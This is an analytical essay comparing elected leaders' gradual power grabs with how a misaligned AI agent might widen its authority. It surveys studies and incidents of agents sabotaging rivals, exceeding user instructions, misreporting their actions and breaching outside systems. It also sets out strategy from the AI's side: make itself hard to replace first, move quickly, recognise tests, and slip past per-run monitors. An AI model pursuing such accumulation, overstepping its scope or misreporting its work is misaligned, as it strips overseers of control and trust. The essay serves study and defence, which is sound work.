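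Replacement would matter less to a misaligned AI if its successors shared its goals, as a leader's successors from the same party might. Developers train successive models by similar methods, sometimes with the older models' help. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that Anthropic credits several of its Claude models with first-draft text for the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Even so, a model could not be sure that the next version shared its goals, because developers change their training partly to remove faults in the previous model.

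### Legal standing

An AI agent cannot issue a decree or claim immunity from prosecution, and it can change the rules only by getting people to adopt its proposals. The law also doesn't protect its gains in power as it protected Orbán's. A Hungarian clerk could not lawfully ignore the new retirement age for judges, but an employee who cancels an agent's permissions breaks a company procedure at most.

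People already adopt some of what AI systems draft. A Brazilian city used AI to write legislation in 2023, and the United States Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with it. *Superintelligence and Law* imagines an agent that drafts lenient rules on cryptocurrency because strict ones would obstruct its own transactions. AI agents cannot sue, but they can hire people through websites built for this. Some legal scholars would give them rights in private law, arguing that this would encourage trade and make people safer. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents might then follow the example of corporations, which learned to shape the law for their own ends once it recognised them.

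An AI could also hold power without any legal status. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) argues that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and is not under someone else's effective control. The supplier agent doesn't meet these conditions while managers check its decisions and can reverse them, but it might if they stopped. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, without claiming that they are persons. But an AI keeps this kind of power only while people leave it alone, because it cannot appeal to a court if its owner takes the power back.

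### Legitimacy

Louis-Napoleon and Correa could point to a popular vote, but an AI system cannot call a plebiscite. If its owner reverses its decisions, it cannot claim that the owner is defying the people.

Users may still defend a system they trust. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes what people lose when they leave an assistant that knows years of their history. They have to teach the new one their preferences, and if they have confided in the old one, leaving is also painful. Rules that let users take their history to another provider would reduce the loss. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, also warn of unhealthy dependence. They add that the company providing the AI shapes the relationship between the AI and the user, so the company may benefit from the user's loyalty more than the AI does.

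This loyalty protects an AI less well than votes protect a president. An election result shows everyone how many people support the winner, whereas users mostly know only about their own attachment. Someone who is fond of an assistant may also not want it to have more authority. Trust can therefore make an AI harder to remove, but it does much less to help it gain more power.

### Inspection

Developers can put an AI model in an invented situation, give it a chance to exceed its authority, repeat the test with small changes, and read the logs. What they learn applies to every copy of the model. Nobody can rerun Fujimori's first term to see how often he would close Congress. Voters take years to work out whether they have elected an autocrat, but an AI that planned to move slowly could not count on its developers being unaware for that long.

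Such tests are less reliable because models often recognise them and behave differently. If a misaligned model recognises nine tests in ten and exceeds its authority whenever it mistakes a test for a real situation, 1,000 trials will expose it about 100 times. If it instead behaves well whenever it has any doubt, the trials may never expose it, but it will also pass up opportunities to exceed its authority in real situations that look like tests. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the harder problem that very capable agents might commit only violations that people cannot readily detect.

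Companies may not want close inspection either. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models regulators who can penalise only what they detect. In that model, a vendor gains by limiting transparency whenever openness would add more in penalties than in new business. Inspection makes the gradual route less attractive to an AI only where somebody has a reason to inspect.

### Copies

A president has to recruit people, who may refuse, as Castillo's did, or leak his plans. An AI does not have to persuade its own copies. Most agents run on a handful of underlying models, so agents that seem separate may act in highly correlated ways, according to *Superintelligence and Law*. Thousands of instances in different firms might each ask for slightly wider access because each had the same reason to, without exchanging messages or making a plan that someone could leak.

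Many small effects can also add up. Lazar gives the example of an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter's views by a fraction of a percent. That is very little power over any one person, but it could decide the election.

However, one copy's failure can affect all the others. If 1,000 instances each overstep once, and people notice one such act in a thousand, there is about a 63 percent chance that they will notice at least one. The developer can then correct or withdraw every copy at once. Having many copies therefore helps a misaligned AI only if people treat what they find as an isolated fault. Correlated behaviour also falls short of a joint strategy, since the instances have different instructions and may work for rival firms.

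### Pace

An AI agent could act much faster than an elected incumbent. Fidesz took about three years to gain firm control of Hungary's Constitutional Court, while a software agent could make a hundred requests for access in an afternoon. *Superintelligence and Law* warns of rapid small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The loop can fail because the intervention comes at the wrong time. If a manager reviews an agent's permissions only once a quarter, the agent may have used them before the review.

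An AI agent's speed is the difference that most clearly favours gradual aggrandizement, but other software can add up the agent's steps as fast as it takes them. A company can cap the total access or spending that an agent gains in a month without judging each request. Hungary's opposition could not have set such a cap on the government's changes, because a retirement age and a map of electoral districts have no common unit. A cap works less well for influence that nobody measures, such as an agent's effect on purchasing when it usually describes one supplier's bid first.

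### Resisters

In Weingast's model, a ruler is safe while two groups of citizens cannot rely on each other to resist. Developers, customers and regulators would have to resist an AI, and each can do a good deal alone. A customer can cut off its own agent, and a developer can withdraw a model from all its customers. The gradual route is therefore less attractive for an AI than for a president, whom nobody can remove alone.

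Firms need to coordinate once any firm that withdraws its agent alone would lose ground to competitors. There is also no clear threshold for everyone to watch, since managers may disagree about whether an agent's request for wider access shows initiative or is a warning sign. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find that governments regulate AI by analogy with products, infrastructure or platforms. The rules are scattered across data protection, product safety and competition law, and much of the attention comes after developers have made design choices that are hard to undo.

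Developers and customers may even disagree about who should set the limits on an AI system's use. Anthropic and the Pentagon, the two organisations best placed to limit what Claude did, spent much of 2026 in such a dispute. Early that year, Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using Claude, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits against it.

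### The calculation for an AI system

In the earlier illustrative calculation, an incumbent needed ten steps to reach full power. If s is the chance that opponents stop him at each step and r is the removal risk, his chance of completing all ten is

((1 − s) × (1 − r))^10

The table repeats the calculation for an AI, again with invented figures. The replaceable AI has a 20 percent chance of losing its position each month.

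| Case | Risk of being stopped, per step | Removal risk, per step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected incumbent, as before | 5% | 2% | 49% |
| Replaceable AI, one step a month | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| The same, but reviewers miss nearly every step | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| Replaceable AI, ten steps in one month | 5% | 2.2% | 48% |
| AI that its owner can hardly replace | 5% | 0.5% | 57% |
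| The same, but reviewers miss nearly every step | 1% | 0.5% | 86% |
| AI that its owner can hardly replace, with alert reviewers | 20% | 0.5% | 10% |

A replaceable AI that takes one step a month almost never completes all its steps. Hiding from reviewers barely helps, because the AI would finish only 11 percent of the time even if nobody stopped a step. Moving faster helps much more, because the AI can then finish before anyone replaces it. An AI that its owner can hardly replace is more likely to finish than the president.

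The two risks enter the formula in the same way, so the formula alone cannot show that removal matters more. Alert reviewers can stop even an AI that nobody can replace, as the last row shows. But the difficulty of withdrawing the system also affects what happens after a refusal. A manager who distrusts a request from a replaceable agent can switch to another, while a manager who cannot replace the agent will probably refuse the request and keep using the agent. The agent can then try again later, as a president can after a court strikes down one of his laws.

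The removal risk may also change along the way. Suppose it starts at 20 percent and halves with each step, because each step makes the AI harder to replace. The chance of completing ten steps is then 39 percent, compared with 6 percent if the removal risk stayed at 20 percent. An AI that planned to gain power gradually should therefore make itself hard to replace first, much as elected incumbents often begin with the courts.

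A misaligned AI might not cooperate even if the gradual route had poor odds. If it expected to lose its position anyway and cared only about control, one open breach with a 10 percent chance of success would be a better choice than a ten-step route with a 6 percent chance.

### Dependence as tenure

The closest thing an AI has to a term of office is its owner's dependence on it. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find it increasingly difficult to do so because it has no workable alternative. A president's term is set by law and he knows when it ends, while an AI's depends on how much its owner would lose by removing it.

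The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a good test because a powerful customer said publicly that it wanted to remove an AI system. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and the armed forces used it for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the armed forces six months to stop using it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only one official could grant exemptions, and only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

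Staff resisted anyway. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes employees "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude, and an agency's chief information officer who planned to delay, hoping the dispute would end. Some analysts went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start.

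The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month. By 10 September, the change was about 90 percent complete, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting two weeks later (Federal Times 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In early October, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (carried in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

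The Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Claude and used it in a war during that time. South Korea's Constitutional Court took about four months to remove Yoon after his impeachment, and his powers were suspended throughout. The comparison somewhat overstates how hard Claude was to remove, because Hegseth's complaint was about Anthropic's contract terms and he chose a six-month deadline. If officials had believed that Claude was sabotaging their work, they could have switched it off at once and accepted the disruption.

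Accounts conflict on how hard the change was. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told an interviewer that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs Maven, the military's main data platform, which had used Claude. Michael said the work on Maven had moved to other models months before September, but the BBC's sources said Claude was still widely used until about a week before the announcement. Sankar and Michael both had reason to make the change look easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who spoke anonymously.

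No one has reported that Claude did anything to cause this delay. The delay lasted because people found Claude useful and had built their work around it. A source close to Palantir, quoted in Scientific American, said that swapping one model for another is simple and that the hardest part is rewiring everything built around it afterwards. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the Pentagon lost a little control for a few weeks because it reached its goal late, but no AI gained any.

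Other research explains how organisations become more dependent on AI. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), changing providers may require work such as retraining and re-evaluating models, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff. The cost may deter even well-resourced organisations. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) adds that a firm can come to depend on particular AI models to build its software as well as to run it. Such a firm might need the AI's help to build a replacement for it.

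People may also lose the ability to judge the AI's work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models the benefit of relying on AI as

U = P/C + r × n

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort they take, n the number of people who use the AI, and r the extra benefit each user gets from every other. (This r has nothing to do with removal risk.) Quality falls as more people delegate without checking, because errors spread unnoticed. Suppose that doing a job by hand gives a quality of 0.95 for an effort of 1, a benefit of 0.95. With AI, the quality is 0.9 for an effort of 0.3, a benefit of 3 even if nobody else uses it. If errors then cut the quality to 0.5, the benefit is still about 1.7, so each person keeps delegating although the results are much worse. By then some of them can no longer tell.

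*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) takes a more relaxed view of firms that use AI to build their own software. These firms depend on an AI provider, but several providers offer comparable models and the firm keeps its code, so changing provider costs less than leaving a traditional software vendor. The Pentagon's experience partly supports this. Google, OpenAI and xAI were all available, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He also said that relying on a single model, whichever it was, had been a mistake.

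Sienicki and Sienicki suggest similar precautions: independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures. Having several competing models protects an owner well against a misaligned one, because the owner can drop it without much disruption. It does less to prevent drift. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, most of the work that analysts had handed to Claude went to those models instead of back to the analysts.

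## What have AI agents done with the authority they were given?

As far as anyone has reported, Claude did nothing to prolong its stay at the Pentagon. Other AI agents have gone beyond their assigned work, and researchers have begun to collect such cases and test for them. Typically, an agent changes, deletes or publishes something it should have left alone. Executive aggrandizement goes further, because the incumbent keeps the power he gains and uses it to gain more.

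### Permission and assignment

In 2025 Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon had assigned to fix a bug, took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Kiro had an engineer's access, which let it make the change that caused the outage, although nobody had asked for that change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in a study of 695 incidents from two public databases.

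An agent's technical permission is what a computer system will let it do, and its assigned scope is the work a person or organisation has given it. A scope violation is an action that the system allows but the assignment doesn't cover. Yoon did something similar in 2024, when soldiers went to the National Assembly on his orders although the constitution gave him no power to stop it from meeting.

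Companies usually grant more permission than any one task needs. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, explains that they grant permissions by role and rarely change them, but assign tasks from hour to hour. An account may be able to cancel any job in a software project when the current task involves only one. Employees also have more permission than their tasks need. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has done something wrong, even if the system allowed it, and firms rely on custom and review to discourage this. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that such controls don't transfer directly to software, because an agent has no career or reputation to lose.

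### Kanchi's experiment

Kanchi tested eight models in two simulated workplaces to find out when an agent would use permissions that went beyond its assignment. In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepared a software release. Each had a written record of which jobs were its own, and both needed machines from the same limited pool to meet a deadline. The system also let each agent cancel or restart the other's jobs. Nobody told the agents to interfere with each other, and an agent that made good choices could finish in time without interfering.

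The reward followed the formula

R = (1 − λ) × S + λ × (50 + (S − P) / 2)

where S is the agent's own score, P is the other agent's score, and λ sets how competitive the reward is. Suppose an agent is heading for 0 while the other is heading for 100. If λ is 1, its reward will be 0, but if it wrecks the other's release so that both score 0, its reward rises to 50. If λ is 0, it gains nothing from sabotage.

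Kanchi varied whether the reward was competitive, whether the agent's list of options included the action against the other agent, and whether the list stated what that action would achieve. Three models ran 52 episodes under each combination. The table gives the number of episodes with a scope violation.

| Reward | How the options presented the action | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
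|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tool for sabotage in every condition, so permission alone did not produce violations. Violations appeared when the action was listed, and competition and a stated payoff made them common. An agent may still violate its scope without such a list, as GLM-5 did in 1 of 10 episodes of a smaller, earlier test in the other workplace. GLM-5 returned no text in roughly a third of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so some of its results of zero violations may be failures to respond.

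Agents mostly exceeded their scope for the sake of the reward. In 347 of 396 violations, the agent's written reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent. An incumbent also compares himself with his rivals, but these agents were trying to win one round of a game that gave them no way to keep a larger role afterwards.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, violated their scope in 0 of 100 episodes. In the most tempting condition of the smaller test, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 did so in 9 of 10. The 0 of 100 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines two models and several conditions, including one that didn't list the action. Each newer model faced the most tempting condition only ten times, and a model that violates its scope a quarter of the time could by luck go ten episodes without a violation. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5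 showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

The newer models usually refused because sabotage would be harmful or unfair. Only about 28 percent of their refusals mentioned whose job it was. An agent that refuses because of harm or unfairness might still accept a little more access if doing so hurt nobody, and most steps in a gradual widening of authority would be small and hurt nobody.

Kanchi's paper is a single-author preprint, and its simulated workplaces have only two agents. The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of 1,247 episodes. A simulation showed that it could have finished with perfect play, but the models may not have been able to work out how, so the results don't show that they gave up an honest route they could have used.

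### Stopping the violations

Kanchi then tried two defences in the second workplace, a queue of security incidents where both agents could meet their deadlines honestly. One was a program that refused any action on a resource assigned to the other agent. The other was a smaller model that judged each action before the system carried it out. Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 violated its scope in 27 of 40 episodes and DeepSeek in 24, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 and 14 episodes respectively. With either defence, there were no scope violations, and the other agent missed its deadline in at most one episode.

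Neither defence could stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to get ahead in the queue, because each agent was allowed to set that severity. In one episode, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. This behaviour is closer to executive aggrandizement than the sabotage was. Fidesz mostly used powers that its majority really had, and a check limited to whether parliament was allowed to change the retirement age would have approved the change.

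### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a broader test called AuthorizationBench. They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded a user's instructions. For example, a user might ask which emails she could delete, and the agent would delete some itself. They varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to turn these cases into 286 tasks. Each task specifies in advance which actions would exceed the instructions, and the simulated computer doesn't block those actions.

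Four models attempted every task with low and high reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6 percent for the worst. The rate was almost the same, 19.1 percent, in runs where the agent completed the task. More reasoning effort made almost no difference.

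Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of matched runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 percent when malicious instructions were planted in their material. Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when doing so would directly harm safety or privacy, and in 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits poorly with the refusals Kanchi recorded, which were mostly about harm. However, the two studies used different models and different temptations, and sabotaging a rival is more obviously harmful than most of what Zhang's tasks involve.

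Zhang and colleagues say a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. This probably overstates the risk in everyday use, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped. But they counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, framework, effort and subject. Agents that ask may be more careful in general, so asking may not be what kept them within bounds. The simulated user answered every question and always refused a proposal that exceeded the instructions. A real manager might be away, or might approve the proposal without reading it.

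*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The search found 4,367 posts in which a user described an agent handling delegated work in an unexpected way, and these posts contained 6,623 separate failures. Agents widened the task without being asked in 7.5 percent of the failures and took a consequential step without asking first in 4.2 percent. In 15.4 percent, the agent kept running without making progress, and in 1.2 percent, the user complained that it asked for permission too often.

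These are shares of complaints and don't measure how often agents overstep per task. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often people posted about a kind of failure and how many participants had experienced it. Participants also thought the most serious failures, including acting without asking, would be the hardest to notice. The posts may therefore leave out many of the cases that matter most.

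### The incidents of 2026

Some agents have also entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. In July 2026, as Kanchi recounts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, mistakenly treating every system they could reach as in scope. The same month, OpenAI reported that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

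According to Kanchi, the agents in both cases used access that they technically had but were never meant to use. The California attorney general is investigating the incident at OpenAI.

### Does one breach make the next easier?

In Venezuela, Chávez's government gained a loyal Supreme Court, kept it, and later relied on it to appoint the election officials who protected his successor. The question for AI agents is whether any of their breaches likewise produced a lasting gain that helped them make the next one.

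Neither experiment could have shown an agent slowly expanding its authority. In Kanchi's simulation, an agent that sabotaged its rival received a better score, and then the episode ended. The tasks in AuthorizationBench had a five-minute limit, and Zhang and colleagues say that they do not represent long delegations. Incident records are not much better at showing slow expansion. Wang and colleagues sorted failures by whether they arose during an interaction, when something went wrong, or over time, and some of their cases involve people who had stopped supervising an agent that still seemed to work well. Such an agent could gain authority unnoticed. But incident reports rarely record consistently how long an agent persisted or how widely it could act, so they could easily miss this.

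Agents that remember their earlier work are the most likely to accumulate authority. Many older assistants started each task afresh, with their permissions reset. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, finds that only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority. These works describe ways to grant and check permissions, but offer almost no way to revoke them as circumstances change, let them expire, or check afterwards whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it. Without revocation or expiry, an agent can keep a permission long after the reason for it has gone.

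An agent's memory can also widen the permissions it was given. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that update their own stored notes, skills and procedures. It argues that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it with more authority or in a wider setting than intended. Suppose a manager lets the supplier agent pay one urgent invoice without a second signature. The agent notes the exception and applies it to the next urgent invoice. Later it summarises its notes as a rule that urgent invoices need no second signature, and other agents copy the rule, although the manager approved only one payment.

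This is similar to the model by Howell and colleagues, in which each claim that a court upholds becomes a precedent for later ones. In that model, the executive wants more authority, whereas the supplier agent may have kept the rule only because it helped finish tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't have permission to apply an update more widely just because the update is useful. So far, the evidence fits unplanned drift better than a deliberate strategy. A misaligned agent could exploit the same process on purpose, but none of these studies reports one that did.

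People's reactions could make drift more likely. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated a failure as less serious, and were more willing to go on delegating, if they had experienced it themselves than if they had only read about it. Voters may likewise get used to small breaches by an incumbent. But the survey recruited frequent users of agents, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using them after a bad experience. Those who continued may also have learned to limit the damage, for instance by reviewing every change before accepting it.

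### Permissions that narrow and expire

Several researchers propose to prevent the gradual widening of an agent's authority by making that authority shrink unless somebody renews it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation like a contract whose conditions the system checks whenever the agent acts. A permission might last ten seconds, or apply only inside the company's network. If the agent passes part of its work to another agent, that agent receives a narrower permission. If a manager let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, no agent further down the chain could edit budgets either.

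Expiry dates can greatly reduce the number of permissions an agent accumulates. An agent that gained one extra permission every month would hold 24 after two years if permissions never expired, but only three if each lasted three months. This limit works even if nobody notices a problem, because the permissions lapse by default.

Term limits have the same advantage, since they set a date that everyone can check and remove the incumbent without proof of wrongdoing. But they also bind people who might want to keep the incumbent. French voters could not lawfully re-elect Louis-Napoleon in 1852, whereas a company can renew its agent's permissions as often as it likes. A manager who approves every renewal without looking will bring the total back to 24, and this is most likely when the business depends on the agent.

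A known deadline for leaving power may also provoke a self-coup, as it did with Louis-Napoleon. A misaligned agent about to lose its access would have a similar reason to use it while it could. Very short permissions reduce this risk, because an agent with an hour's access to one file can do little with it and loses little when it expires, but they also create more work. Kanchi doubts that firms can fit permissions to each task, since none rewrites its access rules for every ticket. Ibrahim and Li try to avoid this rewriting by adding their checks on top of a firm's existing rules.

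Such checks work best when somebody has written down exactly who may do what. Kanchi's defences had a simple list of which incident belonged to which agent. But if a manager tells an agent to "sort out the supplier records", software has no clear boundary to enforce. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named enforcement at the moment an agent acts as one of the two main unsolved problems.

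*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on the authority of agents that change after deployment. The user sets the ceiling when granting authority. Below it, an agent's authority can shrink freely but can grow only if specified evidence supports the increase. Evidence that the agent produces about itself can never raise the ceiling. This would stop the process that Howell and colleagues model, because refusal becomes automatic once the agent's total authority reaches the ceiling.

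Constitutions also set ceilings on authority, and incumbents with enough votes have amended them. The supplier agent's owner could likewise issue a new grant with a higher ceiling, perhaps on the agent's recommendation. A ceiling therefore protects people against authority that grows unnoticed, but not against an owner who keeps raising it.

### Reviewing the whole

An agent's actions can each be permitted and still add up to something its user never allowed. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to tell others when its user is free but not why she is busy. If it offers different meeting times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, the times reveal something about the interview. Each message looks innocent on its own, so a reviewer would have to compare what the assistant does in different situations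 to notice the pattern.

One paper proves that a monitor which looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation that is visible only across runs. None of the six existing monitors it examined compares runs. In a different test, an agent exceeded what its user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted on its own. Checking each action against the user's request made no measurable difference, while checking the combined actions prevented all the violations.

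Scheppele made a similar argument about Hungary, where laws that each looked ordinary were harmful in combination. A court can consider their combined effect if it has the power to review it and the government didn't choose its judges. A review of an AI agent needs the same independence. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may share its faults. The reviewer also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, because the agent had misreported what it did in 10.3 percent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected.

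Human reviewers are less likely to share the agent's faults, but they get tired. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check an automated system came to accept its recommendations without much scrutiny. Reviewing a monthly summary of everything an agent has gained would take less attention than approving each request, but the review can come too late. Pandey and colleagues show that comparing runs gives only statistical evidence when an agent's behaviour varies by chance, so a reviewer may need many runs before concluding that something is wrong.

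Even a correct ruling may not undo the damage. Hungary's judges won their case over the retirement age, but few got their influential posts back. Chen and colleagues find little research on whether developers can fully remove an unsafe rule once an agent has stored it and other agents have built on it. Blocking the next unsigned payment doesn't delete every copy of the rule. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend setting stricter limits in advance on actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting a database.

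Reviewers also have to judge actions that stay within an agent's scope, like the exaggerated severity ratings in Kanchi's simulation. Kanchi suggests checking an action's effects as well as whether the agent may take it. But a reviewer would then have to tell an agent doing its job energetically from one harming others, without trusting information from the agent. Observers of a court reform face much the same problem when their main source on why the courts needed changing is the government that proposed the reform.
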